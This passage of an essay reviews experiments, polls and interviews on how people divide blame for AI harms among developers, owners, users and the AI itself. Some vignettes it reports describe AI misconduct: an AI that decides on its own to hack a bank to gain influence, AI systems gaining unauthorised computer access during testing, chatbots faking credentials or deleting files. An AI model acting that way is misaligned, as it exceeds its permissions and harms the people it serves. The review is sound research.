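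Joo begins with a real case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center gave early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, although residents were working on the front lines. Its leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to a complex algorithm, and protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo calls the danger here moral scapegoating, or blaming someone for a bad outcome to deflect one's own responsibility. A questionnaire can't easily detect that motive, so Joo tests whether people blame the AI more and some human party less. More blame for the AI isn't enough evidence by itself, because people may be blaming everyone more.

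### Names, hobbies and a dog

In Joo's second study, 163 people judged an AI that put high-status people first in the queue for vaccines, an AI that censored important news, or both. Some read a plain description of the AI. Others read a description that presented it as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. Microsoft had a real chatbot called Tay, which posted racist tweets in 2016, so the name may have influenced a few participants. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

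In the third study, on violent videos shown to a three-year-old, 101 participants divided a fixed 100% of the responsibility. In the humanlike version, the AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar. Joo also gave the humans clear roles. A programmer called Hana developed the AI, and the company Videy, which had its own AI management team, planned and funded it.

| Party | Study 2, plain | Study 2, humanlike | Study 3, plain | Study 3, humanlike |
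|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | not listed | not listed | 31.0% | 30.1% |

In both studies, people blamed the AI more when it had a personality, but still less than any human party. In the second study, blame rose by about 0.7 points, less than a third of the rise for the factory robot George when it acted on purpose. Describing a program's hobbies doesn't persuade many people that it has a mind. The average rating of Tay's mind was 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.3 for the plain AI.

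In the second study, the company's blame was 0.4 points higher in the humanlike version, and the programmer's and government's ratings were also slightly higher. Any of these three rises could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the company, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so if scapegoating reduced the company's blame at all, the reduction was probably very small.

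In the third study the company's share did fall, by about 6 percentage points. Joo reports a *p*-value of .045, meaning that a fall at least this large would occur 4.5% of the time if the description made no difference. The test was one-tailed, which counts only differences in one direction. Joo had predicted that some human party would lose blame, but not which of the four. A two-tailed test would give about .09, which is above the usual threshold of .05. The study was also small for detecting a fall of this size, since Joo planned it to detect a difference of half a standard deviation and the fall was about a third of one.

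So people blamed the company less in one of the two experiments, and only when they divided a fixed total of blame. The correlation between perceived mind and lower blame for the company in Joo's first study also depended on dividing a fixed total. Joo treats the results as an early sign that scapegoating is possible. Even that may be too strong, because the third study changed more than Tony's personality. Participants also read that he had situational awareness and could make intentional decisions, which gave anyone who believed it a good reason to blame him.

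Giving an AI a name also doesn't stop people from thinking worse of other AIs when it causes harm. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) told participants about an assistant called Ezal, described as either an AI or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software at work. Participants told about the AI thought worse of AIs in general afterwards, but those told about the human did not think worse of humans in general.

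### Who is the subject of the sentence

Grammar can affect how much people blame a person. In an older experiment, some participants read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and ignited a tablecloth, and others that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether wording has the same effect when the subject of the sentence is an AI. Technology firms often write such sentences, as when Google says that its model Gemini can "understand" code.

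The 122 participants, students at the University of South Carolina, read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model made by a company called Health A.I. The model recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold that put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew" about users, and then "made an error". In the instrument version, the company created a model for giving advice based on the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

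On a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated the company's responsibility at about 70 on average, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 43. The wording barely changed these averages. The AI's rating was 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. The company's rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72.1) than in the instrument version (69.3), although Petersen and Almor expected the agent version to protect the company.

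The paper nevertheless concludes that agentive wording protects companies. The average answer for the AI was 49, but 16 people answered 0, 12 answered 50 and 11 answered 100, which shows deep disagreement about whether a program can be responsible at all. Petersen and Almor argue that averages mean little for such data, so they used a regression model for ranked answers and added each student's experience with AI. In that analysis, only students with little experience held the AI more responsible when they read the agent version. They also report that the agent version lowered the responsibility students assigned to the company, especially among the more experienced students.

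The result for the AI is plausible but modest (*p* = .032). The result for the company is harder to accept. The company's median was almost the same in the agent version (72) and the instrument version (71), and medians don't have the problem that affects the averages. Also, when a model lets the effect of wording depend on experience, the basic coefficient for wording describes only people at one level of experience. The company's coefficients have the same signs as the AI's, so if Petersen and Almor coded the two versions the same way in both models, inexperienced students held the company *more* responsible in the agent version, which would fit the raw averages.

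The wording could still have a small protective effect for the company. Based on the published standard deviations, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points in the company's rating to a rise of about 11. Both versions also ended with families preparing to sue Health A.I., which may have drawn attention to the company regardless of the grammar. Experience with AI made a much bigger difference than wording. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI an average rating of 60, compared with 34 from the quarter with the most. The company's ratings did not correlate with experience.

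A much larger experiment had similar results. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants judged short cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

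Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit "some effect". With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on the responsibility assigned to the developer, the user or the AI. For language models alone, it favoured no effect for the developer and was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

Rankings can miss large changes in blame, since a developer can lose a lot of it and still come first. To check that a single reading session could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave another group alarming articles about AI catastrophes. That group became more negative about AI's effect on society, but the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers, so it is unclear whether any text of this kind could have changed the rankings. Participants also read about AI in general and then judged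 unrelated cases, whereas those in the studies by Joo and by Petersen and Almor read descriptions of the system that did the harm. The experiment is therefore better evidence about press coverage than about a firm's description of its own chatbot, and Hou and colleagues leave open that years of such coverage might have an effect.

### Explanations, and data as an excuse

A firm can also influence what people learn about why its system did something. Some scholars hope AI systems that explain their decisions will make it easier to hold humans responsible. Others worry that firms will design the explanations to deflect blame. Lima and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in all three of their studies.

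In the first study, a technology firm uses an AI system to reject a job applicant called Taylor. Her rejection email gives no reason, says that she lacks experience, or says that the system rejected her because she is a woman. In the other two studies, a hospital's system classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient and leaves her waiting for eight hours. The discriminatory reason there is that the patient is a woman or, in some versions of the third study, African American. Lima and colleagues call the firm and the hospital "users", but both run the system and apply it to other people, so they correspond to a chatbot's owner. Participants rated blame from 0 to 6. Each cell below gives the average rating with no explanation, an ordinary one and a discriminatory one.

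| Party | Study 1, hiring (209 people) | Study 2, hospital (406 people) | Study 3, hospital (538 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3.5 / 3.8 / 5.3 | 4.3 / 4.0 / 5.0 | 3.9 / 4.0 / 4.9 |
| Owner | 3.9 / 3.9 / 5.1 | 4.7 / 4.5 / 5.1 | 4.7 / 4.7 / 4.9 |
| AI system | 3.3 / 2.7 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 3.0 / 3.7 | 3.1 / 3.2 / 3.2 |

Compared with no explanation, an ordinary explanation made no reliable difference to how much participants blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation raised blame of the developer by 1.7 points in the hiring study and by 0.7 and 1.0 in the hospital studies. It raised blame of the owner by 1.2 points in the hiring study but only about 0.3 in the hospital studies, where participants already blamed the hospital heavily. Blame of the machine hardly changed. Lima and colleagues suggest this is because people don't think a machine has the mental capacities needed to hold a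 prejudice.

Unlike Joo's hobbies, these explanations contain evidence. A system that rejects Taylor for being a woman must have taken her sex into account, and somebody built it or failed to check it. A slur is at least as clear a sign of discrimination, so it should also lead people to blame the developer and owner. But a chatbot's developer could truthfully reply that nobody wrote a rule telling it to use slurs and that it learned them from data.

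Lima and colleagues came close to testing that reply. In their third study, some participants also read that the hospital's system had learned from past decisions about patients, "without explicit rules" from its developers. This had no reliable effect on blame for the developer, the hospital or the machine. The researchers meant the passage to make the system seem more autonomous, but dropped it from their main analysis because it barely did. The result therefore can't show how people would assign blame if they believed that the developer had no control, though it suggests that mentioning data won't easily convince them of that. People may also react differently to a firm that brings up its data after being caught, since in the study the narrator gave this information before any harm occurred.

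*Who's Sorry Now* is closer to that situation, because its chatbot apologises after a complaint. A user, Alice, says she likes problem-solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. The 162 participants compared three apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred from each pair. One apology was just "I'm sorry". An empathic one acknowledged that biased advice can unfairly limit people's choices. An explanatory one attributed the chatbot's "biased assumption" to stereotypes and societal biases in its training set.

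Participants most often chose explanatory apologies for an invented citation and a wrong booking time. For the biased advice, they preferred the empathic apology. They did not reliably prefer the apology that cited training data to a bare "I'm sorry", and some thought it deflected blame onto the data. Across all three kinds of error, about 12% of the people who rejected an explanatory apology called it an excuse or an attempt to shift blame.

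This is a warning for firms, but the experiment measured which apology people liked, not whom they blamed. In the disliked apology, the chatbot both talked like a person about its own assumption and cited its data, so the dislike could come from either. In their written reactions to the biased advice, about 9% of participants attributed the error to training data and 12% to programming. The figure for data is well above that of Franklin and colleagues, who found that about 1% of tweets assigning blame blamed data. But these participants had read apologies that named the training set, and some may have meant only that data caused the error.

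Participants also explained how far chatbots are responsible for what they do. About 39% described chatbots as code that does what it is programmed to do, 31% pointed to the humans behind them, and 30% said that a machine without consciousness can't be accountable. Some participants distinguished the programmer from the company, but the published categories don't. The category for humans also includes users, so there is no count of how many would blame the company. Some participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), including some who did not use AI, also held the programmer or developer responsible because they saw them as the cause of anything the AI did.

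### How much a firm could gain

When people can rate each party freely, those who blame the machine more also seem to blame the people who made it more, rather than trading one off against the other as scapegoating implies. In the studies by Lima and colleagues, participants who explained their ratings by pointing to the machine's own role blamed both the machine and the developer more than others did, with the developer's ratings about 0.3 points higher. Participants who rejected blaming a machine tended to blame the developer slightly less. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Joo's second study, in which all the ratings rose slightly when the AI had a personality.

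Some people do excuse the firm. One mock juror in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting a company's business files and saw no reason to blame the deployer separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror gave the AI 35% for the same deletion but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Describing a chatbot as an independent colleague may well encourage the first juror's reasoning, but the experiments suggest that it doesn't persuade enough people to change average blame much.

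Joo's third study gives the most favourable estimate for a firm that personifies its product, a reduction of about 6 percentage points in the company's share of responsibility. Even that overstates the benefit, because the share of Hana, the programmer, rose by almost 3 points, and if she works for Videy, her fault is also the firm's. Together the company, its management team and Hana received 83% of the responsibility with the plain AI and 79% with Tony, the personified one. But Tony can't pay for anything. If his share is divided among the humans in proportion to their own, the firm's side has 88% in both versions. Giving the AI a personality would then have changed how people divided blame within the firm but left the firm's total almost the same.

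I would therefore not expect a firm to gain much by presenting its chatbot as a person.

The case for citing training data is even weaker, because no experiment has compared blame for firms that do so with blame for firms that don't. The closest evidence suggests that citing the data does little to make developers seem less in control and can sound like an excuse after a biased answer.

The calculation for Videy assumes that people would divide the machine's blame proportionally. Joo's list included no user or victim who might receive some of that blame, while Nguyen and colleagues' list included both. Of the 26 judgments in which blame went beyond proportional shares, it went to the user in 16 and the victim in 13, including three in which it went to both.

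## Experiments that change what the user did

A firm whose chatbot produces hate can also blame the user. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said the chatbot had been too compliant with users. How well that defence works should depend on what the user did. Some users ask for hate outright, others provoke it by baiting the chatbot or refusing to drop an argument, and some, like the shopper with the late parcel, do neither. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares these users, so the closest evidence comes from stories about a bank theft and a blog post full of disinformation.

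### An order, a request and a passing remark

All five studies by Carro and Lagnado use the story of Henry Brown and the Zonda National Bank. In the first study, where Brown asked only for money, participants blamed the AI system more than him. They also thought the AI system had done more to cause the loss (80 out of 100, against 42 for Brown) and had foreseen it better (68 against 38). Participants mentioned intent or foresight in 26% of their written explanations, autonomy in 20% and the breaking of a norm in 18%.

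In the second study, 159 people each read one of three versions. In one, Brown ordered the system to get money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In another, he asked only for money, as in the first study, and the system chose on its own to steal it. In the last, he gave no instruction but told the system about his political ideas and his wish to fund a campaign. The system concluded that money would increase its own influence and stole some.

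| What Brown did | Blame: Brown / AI | Cause: Brown / AI | Foresight: Brown / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the theft | 87 / 47 | 82 / 62 | 81 / 52 |
| Asked for money | 50 / 74 | 51 / 80 | 42 / 69 |
| Mentioned wanting money | 49 / 73 | 48 / 78 | 41 / 69 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever had chosen the theft. The system did the hacking in all three versions, so they were not simply blaming the last party to act. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which one human instigated a harm and another carried it out, and people generally saw the one who carried it out as the cause. Carro and Lagnado again attribute the difference to the machine's apparent lack of freedom to refuse.

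The 37-point gap between ordering the theft and asking for money doesn't measure the effect of the order alone, because the two versions also describe Brown differently. The first calls him "a malicious user", while the second stresses that he never asked for a crime and that the AI "took the initiative". Someone who asks a chatbot for racist abuse will often be malicious too, but not if they are a novelist writing a bigot's dialogue or a tester checking whether the filter works. Carro and Lagnado point out that a person might order a hack as part of a security test, and that saying so in the story could change the ratings.

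Oddly, participants blamed Brown no less when he asked for nothing than when he asked for money. They again disagreed widely about him, with a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 35 points. The result may also be due to participants having only a machine to blame besides Brown. The later studies, which add other parties, support that explanation.

### Swapping the human and the machine

The third study reverses the roles. Brown now hacks the bank, and a "rogue" AI system either orders the theft or tells him to generate money and leaves the method to him. The money is for the AI's own political campaign, to match Brown's motive in the earlier stories. Some of the 160 participants may have found this hard to take seriously. The table compares their blame ratings with those from the second study.

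| Story | Blame for the one who gives the instruction | Blame for the one who hacks the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the theft, AI obeys | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the theft, human obeys | 57 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses theft | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses theft | 26 | 94 |

When one party orders the theft and the other obeys, the human gets 87 in either role. The machine gets 57 for giving the order and 47 for obeying it, a difference that could be due to chance.

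When the instruction is only to make money, participants blame a human who gives it about twice as much as a machine that gives it. This may be because people expect users to be careful about what they ask powerful software to do. It may also be because the human thief in the last row, whose rating of 94 is the highest in the table, is such an obvious culprit that participants see little reason to blame the machine that gave him a vague suggestion. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

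The swapped stories also bear on how people assign blame when a user acts on a chatbot's answer. A person who copies a chatbot's slur into a public post is in a similar position to Brown as the thief, because in both cases a machine prompted a human, who then decided what to do. If the comparison holds, people would give that person most of the blame for the post, whatever they thought of the chatbot's original reply.

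### Adding a developer, and splitting the machine

In the fourth study, 160 new participants could also blame the system's developer. The developer had ignored a warning from its own tests in the version where Brown ordered the theft, and had not tested adequately in the version where he only asked for money and went grocery shopping.

The fifth study leaves out the developer and splits the AI into two parts. A language model interprets Brown's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources carries them out. Another 160 people rated Brown and each part.

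| Parties in the story | Blame when Brown ordered the theft | Blame when Brown asked for money |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and the AI | Brown 87, AI 47 | Brown 50, AI 74 |
| Brown, the AI and the developer | Brown 88, AI 49, developer 78 | Brown 36, AI 68, developer 82 |
| Brown, the language model and the tool | Brown 93, model 48, tool 50 | Brown 28, model 70, tool 79 |

The paper's account of the fourth study is easy to misread. Its results paragraph repeats the text for the fifth study, and its discussion of the version where Brown asks for money describes the AI as "significantly more blameworthy" without giving the comparison. According to the appendix, participants blamed the developer most, then the AI, then Brown, and all the gaps were statistically reliable.

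Adding other parties to the story does not reduce the blame Brown receives for ordering the theft, which stays between 87 and 93, but it lowers his blame for the harmless request from 50 to 36 or 28. The gap between the malicious Brown and the innocent one therefore grows from 37 points to 51 or 65. Real chatbot cases nearly always involve a developer and often a separate owner, so the wider gaps are probably the better guide to them.

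In the second study, participants put the likelihood of the theft without the malicious Brown at 24 out of 100. In the fourth, they put it at 59, presumably because another customer would sooner or later have come along for a system that its developer knew to be dangerous. On Alicke's culpable control account, people should blame someone less when the harm would have happened anyway, but participants blamed Brown as much in the fourth study as in the second. A user who asks a chatbot for a slur probably can't escape much blame by arguing that it would have produced the slur for anybody.

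The developer's ratings, 77.8 for ignoring its test results and 82.2 for omitting adequate tests, are harder to interpret because the developer's own conduct also changed between the two stories. Releasing a system after a clear warning is arguably worse than neglecting to test it, so the warning may have raised the developer's blame about as much as Brown's malice lowered it. The similar ratings therefore don't show that a user's malice does nothing to reduce the developer's blame.

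Ignorance seems to be a poor excuse for a developer. Participants rated the developer's foresight at 81 when it had seen the test results and 62 when it hadn't tested properly, but they didn't blame it less in the second case. This pattern fits Alicke's idea of process control.

The evidence that adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but not of the AI is statistically weak, and the stories being compared also differ in Brown's stated motive. In the second study, he explains in court that he wanted the money for a political campaign, which may have made him look greedier or more ambitious. The fourth study omits this explanation. The first study provides a better baseline because its story has neither the campaign nor the developer. Brown's blame was 45 there, about 9 points higher than when the developer and the shopping trip were added, and that difference could easily be chance.

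The drop in the fifth study is better supported. Brown's blame fell from 45 in the first study to 28, a 17-point difference that is too large to put down to chance, although the two studies used different people. The fifth study divided the machine in two and added no other human to the story. If that change can lower a user's blame, the cause can't only be that people look for another human to hold responsible. Perhaps any additional party makes the user seem less important, or perhaps the extra detail about how the machine planned and carried out the theft made it clearer how little Brown had contributed.

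### Publishing without checking

Many users involved in a harm asked for something ordinary and passed on the answer without checking it. Between July and September 2023, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore to judge such a user. About half judged a harmful outcome and the rest a beneficial one.

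In a story used by Earp and colleagues, a user named Robin quickly skims a blog post and then publishes it. In the harmful version, the post is full of disinformation that could hurt many people. Robin produces the post by typing some short prompts into either a standard large language model, such as ChatGPT, or a personalised one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. In a third condition, Robin writes the post without a model, using information from the internet. Participants rated how much of the blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it"). They couldn't rate the model, its developer or its owner.

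The table gives the difference in Robin's average blame between conditions, in points out of 100. A positive number means more blame in the condition named first.

| Country | Standard model vs no model | Personalised model vs no model | Personalised vs standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +11.4 | +13.2 | +1.8 |
| United States | +5.5 | +2.7 | −2.7 |
| China | −3.1 | +2.2 | +5.3 |
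| Singapore | no usable data | no usable data | +3.7 |

The researchers discarded the Singapore control group because a programming error had shown it information about language models before participants gave their ratings. Elsewhere, using a model did not reliably reduce the blame Robin received, and British participants clearly blamed Robin more for using one. Among Chinese participants, the difference between the two models was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

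Earp and colleagues didn't expect the British result. They suggest that people may have traced the bad output to faults in Robin's own earlier writing, but that can't explain why Robin also did worse with the standard model. British participants may have thought that a person who lets a machine write a post has more reason to read it carefully. The survey took place less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so using a chatbot may also have seemed more suspect than it does now.

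Participants agreed with each other about how much to blame Robin, the careless publisher, about as much as they did about Brown when he ordered the theft. They agreed much less about Brown when he made the harmless request for money. The published effect sizes imply that blame ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 21 points for Robin, depending on the country, 14 to 23 for Brown when he ordered the theft, and 31 to 35 when he asked for money. One American explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

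The personalised model also provides rare evidence of how people assign credit and blame when they know whose writing a model was trained on. When the post was beneficial, British, American and Singaporean participants gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit if the model had learned from Robin's writing. Blame for the harmful post hardly changed. People seem willing to reward someone for what a model learned from them without punishing them much for it. Blame may have changed so little because the story gives no hint that the disinformation came from Robin's writing. People might blame a person more for hateful output from a model tuned on that person's own hateful posts. The result is also limited evidence about how people judge developers, who choose other people's text and do so in bulk.

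Robin's case involves no failing by a firm. The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues includes such failings, and it suggests that a careless user's share of the blame depends heavily on whether a firm was also at fault. In the leaked-manuscript case, an editor gives an author's unpublished work to an AI system, and the deployer also contributes to the leak. The researchers designed the facts to support assigning about 45% of the fault to the editor, 45% to the deployer and 10% to the author. Once jurors could no longer blame the AI, their average answers came close to this split. In the weight-loss case, by contrast, the user passes an AI-written diet plan to a friend with kidney problems, and the deployer plays no part in causing the harm. In one group, 49 of 54 judgments assigned the deployer no fault.

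Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the shares of fault jurors assigned followed from their own answers about each party's duty and ability to prevent the harm. They compared pairs of parties that a juror thought had caused the harm by accident. In 84% of pairs where one party had more of these two grounds for fault, that party received at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. For example, an editor has a duty to protect a manuscript and can keep it out of a chatbot, whereas nobody expects the shopper with the late parcel to anticipate a slur, and the shopper couldn't block it.

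### From theft and disinformation to hate

None of these experiments includes a hateful reply, so applying them to one requires inference. A user who asks for hate is most like Brown when he ordered the theft, and would probably get most of the blame. The developer would still get some, having scored 78 even when the user had plainly set out to commit a crime.

People may blame the user less than they blamed Brown. Asking for a slur isn't usually a crime, so more people may think the user did nothing seriously wrong, or that a well-made chatbot should have refused. A bank theft also has victims as soon as it happens, while a slur that only its requester reads may seem more pathetic than harmful. But the user looks worse on a social network where the chatbot answers in public, as Grok did on X, because requesting the slur also publishes it.

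An ordinary question that gets a hateful answer is closer to Brown's request for money. His ratings in that version, from 28 to 50, are probably too high for the shopper, because asking about a parcel is a normal use of a shop's chatbot, while telling a powerful AI system to make money quickly is a little reckless, particularly for someone who then goes out for groceries. The AI's ratings of 68 to 79 may also be too high. Carro and Lagnado's stories state that the system weighed its options and decided on the theft, but few people would describe a slur in a delivery update as a decision. Those who don't may blame the developer or the retailer instead.

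*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied users of Character.AI, where people chat with characters that other users have created. Some blamed themselves for unpleasant exchanges, while others blamed the platform or the character's creator. None of the experiments includes such a creator. Writing a character's personality is similar to writing a system prompt, so a creator who makes a character cruel resembles the retailer that tells its chatbot to be "edgy", though usually without a company's resources or profits.

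Provoked hate falls between these cases and has the least evidence. The interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* covered several scenarios in which an AI behaved badly towards a person, and in each, some participants found fault with the person. They thought users should understand the software's limits and stop when it misbehaved. "You can always just walk away," said one, who found it strange to keep arguing with a machine. Another would have switched to another model. Some thought the AI's behaviour was bad but funny, and the human foolish for putting up with it. If people think this about users who merely keep talking, they are unlikely to be kinder to someone who baits a chatbot.

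The user's effort should also affect blame, although no experiment has varied it. If a chatbot produces a slur after one plain request, that counts against both the user, who wanted it, and the developer or owner, who did little to prevent it. If getting the slur takes an hour of tricks, the user was more determined and the safeguards were better. Blame should then shift from the developer or owner to the user for both reasons, unless people think the developer or owner knew about the tricks and didn't block them.

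## Surveys, interviews and public comment

When pollsters ask about chatbot errors in general rather than a specific case, most people blame the company that runs the chatbot. About half as many blame its developer. The polls don't offer training data as an answer, but people can name it in interviews and public posts. AI professionals often do so in interviews, while people on Twitter almost never do.

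### Polls about wrong answers

The largest poll is YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors*, which surveyed more than 18,000 people in 17 markets. It followed news that an airline's chatbot had promised an unavailable discount to a passenger booking a flight for a family emergency. YouGov asked who was most to blame when a chatbot gives inaccurate information. Of the respondents, 54% blamed "the company using the chatbot", 26% blamed "the developer of the company's chatbot", and 3% blamed customers. Another 3% thought nobody was to blame.

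Few experiments compare the owner with the developer this directly. The result is the reverse of the one for George, where participants blamed the developer team more than the car-parts maker that used the robot. The type of harm may explain the difference. An airline makes promises to customers through its chatbot, whereas a robot that cuts a worker raises the question of how it was built. YouGov's wording may also have made the developer sound like a supplier following the company's orders.

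About twice as many people chose the owner as chose the developer, but because respondents could choose only one party, the poll didn't measure how much more they blamed the one they chose. If everyone thought the owner deserved 80 points of blame out of 100 and the developer 75, the developer would get no votes.

YouGov also asked whether companies should generally be responsible for incorrect information that customers get from a chatbot, a website or service staff. The table shows the share who agreed for two of these three sources.

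| | Company's chatbot | Company's website |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 markets | 71% | 79% |
| Great Britain | 81% | 88% |
| United States | 74% | 79% |
| France | 57% | 67% |

Across all markets, 76% of respondents held a company responsible for information from its service staff. The share who held a company responsible was about 8 percentage points lower for information from its chatbot than for information on its website. Most of the difference between countries has little to do with AI. British respondents were 24 points more likely than French ones to hold a company responsible for its chatbot, but they were also 21 points more likely to hold it responsible for its website.

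YouGov's question is about a customer harmed by relying on a wrong answer. In the parcel case, the slur harms drivers who never used the chatbot, and the shopper may lose nothing. People who blame an airline for breaking its word might reason differently about a retailer whose chatbot insults third parties, but YouGov's figures don't show whether they would.

### Polls about more serious harm

In 2026 YouGov asked the British public about blame after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing. A majority (56%) put the blame first on the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% didn't know. People over 65 were somewhat more likely to blame the individuals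 (21%, against 10–14% in other age groups).

Because one firm is both developer and owner here, the poll can't show how people divide blame between the two. In the experiments, people gave "programmers" slightly more blame than companies, but when the poll offered a choice between a firm and the people who work for it, four times as many Britons chose the firm. The cases are too different for a strict comparison, but the poll makes it less likely that participants in the experiments were angry with particular engineers. Some of them probably used "programmer" to mean whoever made the system.

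Questions about liability also produce majorities against companies, though the wording often contributes to this. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted for an advocacy group. In it, 59% agreed that people harmed by faulty recommendations "should be able to hold AI developers and/or deployers liable for damages". Only 20% chose the alternative, that "Congress should protect AI companies from liability if their AI services cause unintended harm". But the alternative gave helping someone to build or use a biological or chemical weapon as its example of unintended harm, and more people might have chosen it if the example had been less serious.

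The trial-consulting firm DOAR (2026) surveyed 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service about suicides that follow conversations with chatbots, and two-thirds supported holding the companies responsible. In Britain, 64% of YouGov's respondents thought companies should be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, while 24% favoured leaving the industry to regulate itself. Majorities of around 60% to 70% across such different questions suggest that the public broadly favours company liability. The surveys do not show which company people would hold liable, because Demand Progress joined developers and deployers with "and/or", and DOAR's "companies that own chatbots" could mean either group.

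The poll closest to hateful output is Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026). In March 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 American adults to rank four parties in answer to the question "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?" These respondents were one of five randomly assigned groups in a survey of 5,000 people, and Verasight weighted each group to match American adults on age, race, sex, income, education and region. The platform where the content was posted ranked first for 12% of respondents, second for 32%, third for 34% and last for 21%.

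Respondents did not clear the platform of blame, although the title makes it sound as if they did. Its average rank among the four parties was about 2.6, close to the 2.5 that random ordering would produce, and about 45% of respondents put it in the top half. People seem to assign a platform a real but secondary share of the blame, which makes sense when it only hosts what somebody else's AI produced. They might judge X more harshly for Grok's posts, because the firm that trained the chatbot was running it on its own platform.

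The same respondents said whether false and harmful political content from an AI should count as the words of "an autonomous speaker" with free-speech protection, or as the product of "a tool used by humans". According to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 45% rejected the autonomous-speaker view, 23% accepted it and 31% took no side. That view combines two ideas, that an AI speaks for itself and that its speech deserves protection, so the 23% who accepted it do not necessarily blame the AI. Some may have accepted it out of a general dislike of restrictions on speech. A person could also think that an AI acts on its own and still deny it free-speech rights.

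Only 3% of respondents in YouGov's poll blamed customers, but far more people blame users when the question is about misinformation. In a survey by the American Press Institute, 56% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans held AI users responsible for misinformation, almost as many as held AI companies responsible (58% and 47%). Respondents could name several parties, which raises every figure, but the larger reason is probably that "AI user" brings to mind someone who makes a fake picture and spreads it, whereas YouGov's customer only asked a question. The same distinction separated the two Henry Browns, one of whom ordered a theft while the other just asked for money. Democrats were also about 10 points more likely than Republicans to blame politicians, social media companies and influencers, so the party gap isn't particular to AI.

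### What people say at greater length

Interviews let researchers hear the reasons behind people's answers, but the samples are small. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 34 young people judged eleven manipulative chatbot replies. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, the false-authority case described earlier, most held the company or its developers responsible. But when a chatbot supported an answer with what looked like made-up academic references, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user.

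A false licence looks like a company's decision, and one participant thought the company had made the model do it on purpose. Invented references look more like a fault in the machine. People may therefore blame the model for an unprompted slur but the company for a slur from a chatbot it made "edgy", although the interviews included no slur that could test this. Two people blamed nobody for the fake counsellor. Another participant thought a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area", so the small print under a chat window may lead at least a few people to blame the company less.

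These counts could easily have missed blame that participants placed on training data. The interviewers offered the model, the company or developers, and the user as examples of who might be responsible. One participant said the model "might have bias", which the researchers read as a possible reference to flaws in its training data, but they still counted the answer as blaming the model. Participants were also slow to think about data without prompting. Only 15 of the 34 saw anything manipulative in a chatbot summarising a paywalled article without saying where its information came from, the lowest figure for any of the eleven scenarios.

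*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports interviews with 44 people who work with AI. Thirty took part in 2021 and 27 in 2023, including 13 who took part in both years. Most interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes. When participants discussed who was responsible for harms to society, such as bias, they pointed to the data more often than to anything else.

Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, described AI systems in two ways that left nobody to blame. In 2021 he called them "bits on bits on bits on bits", built up by so many people that nobody had full accountability. Two years later he said that a computer is only as biased as the data people put into it.

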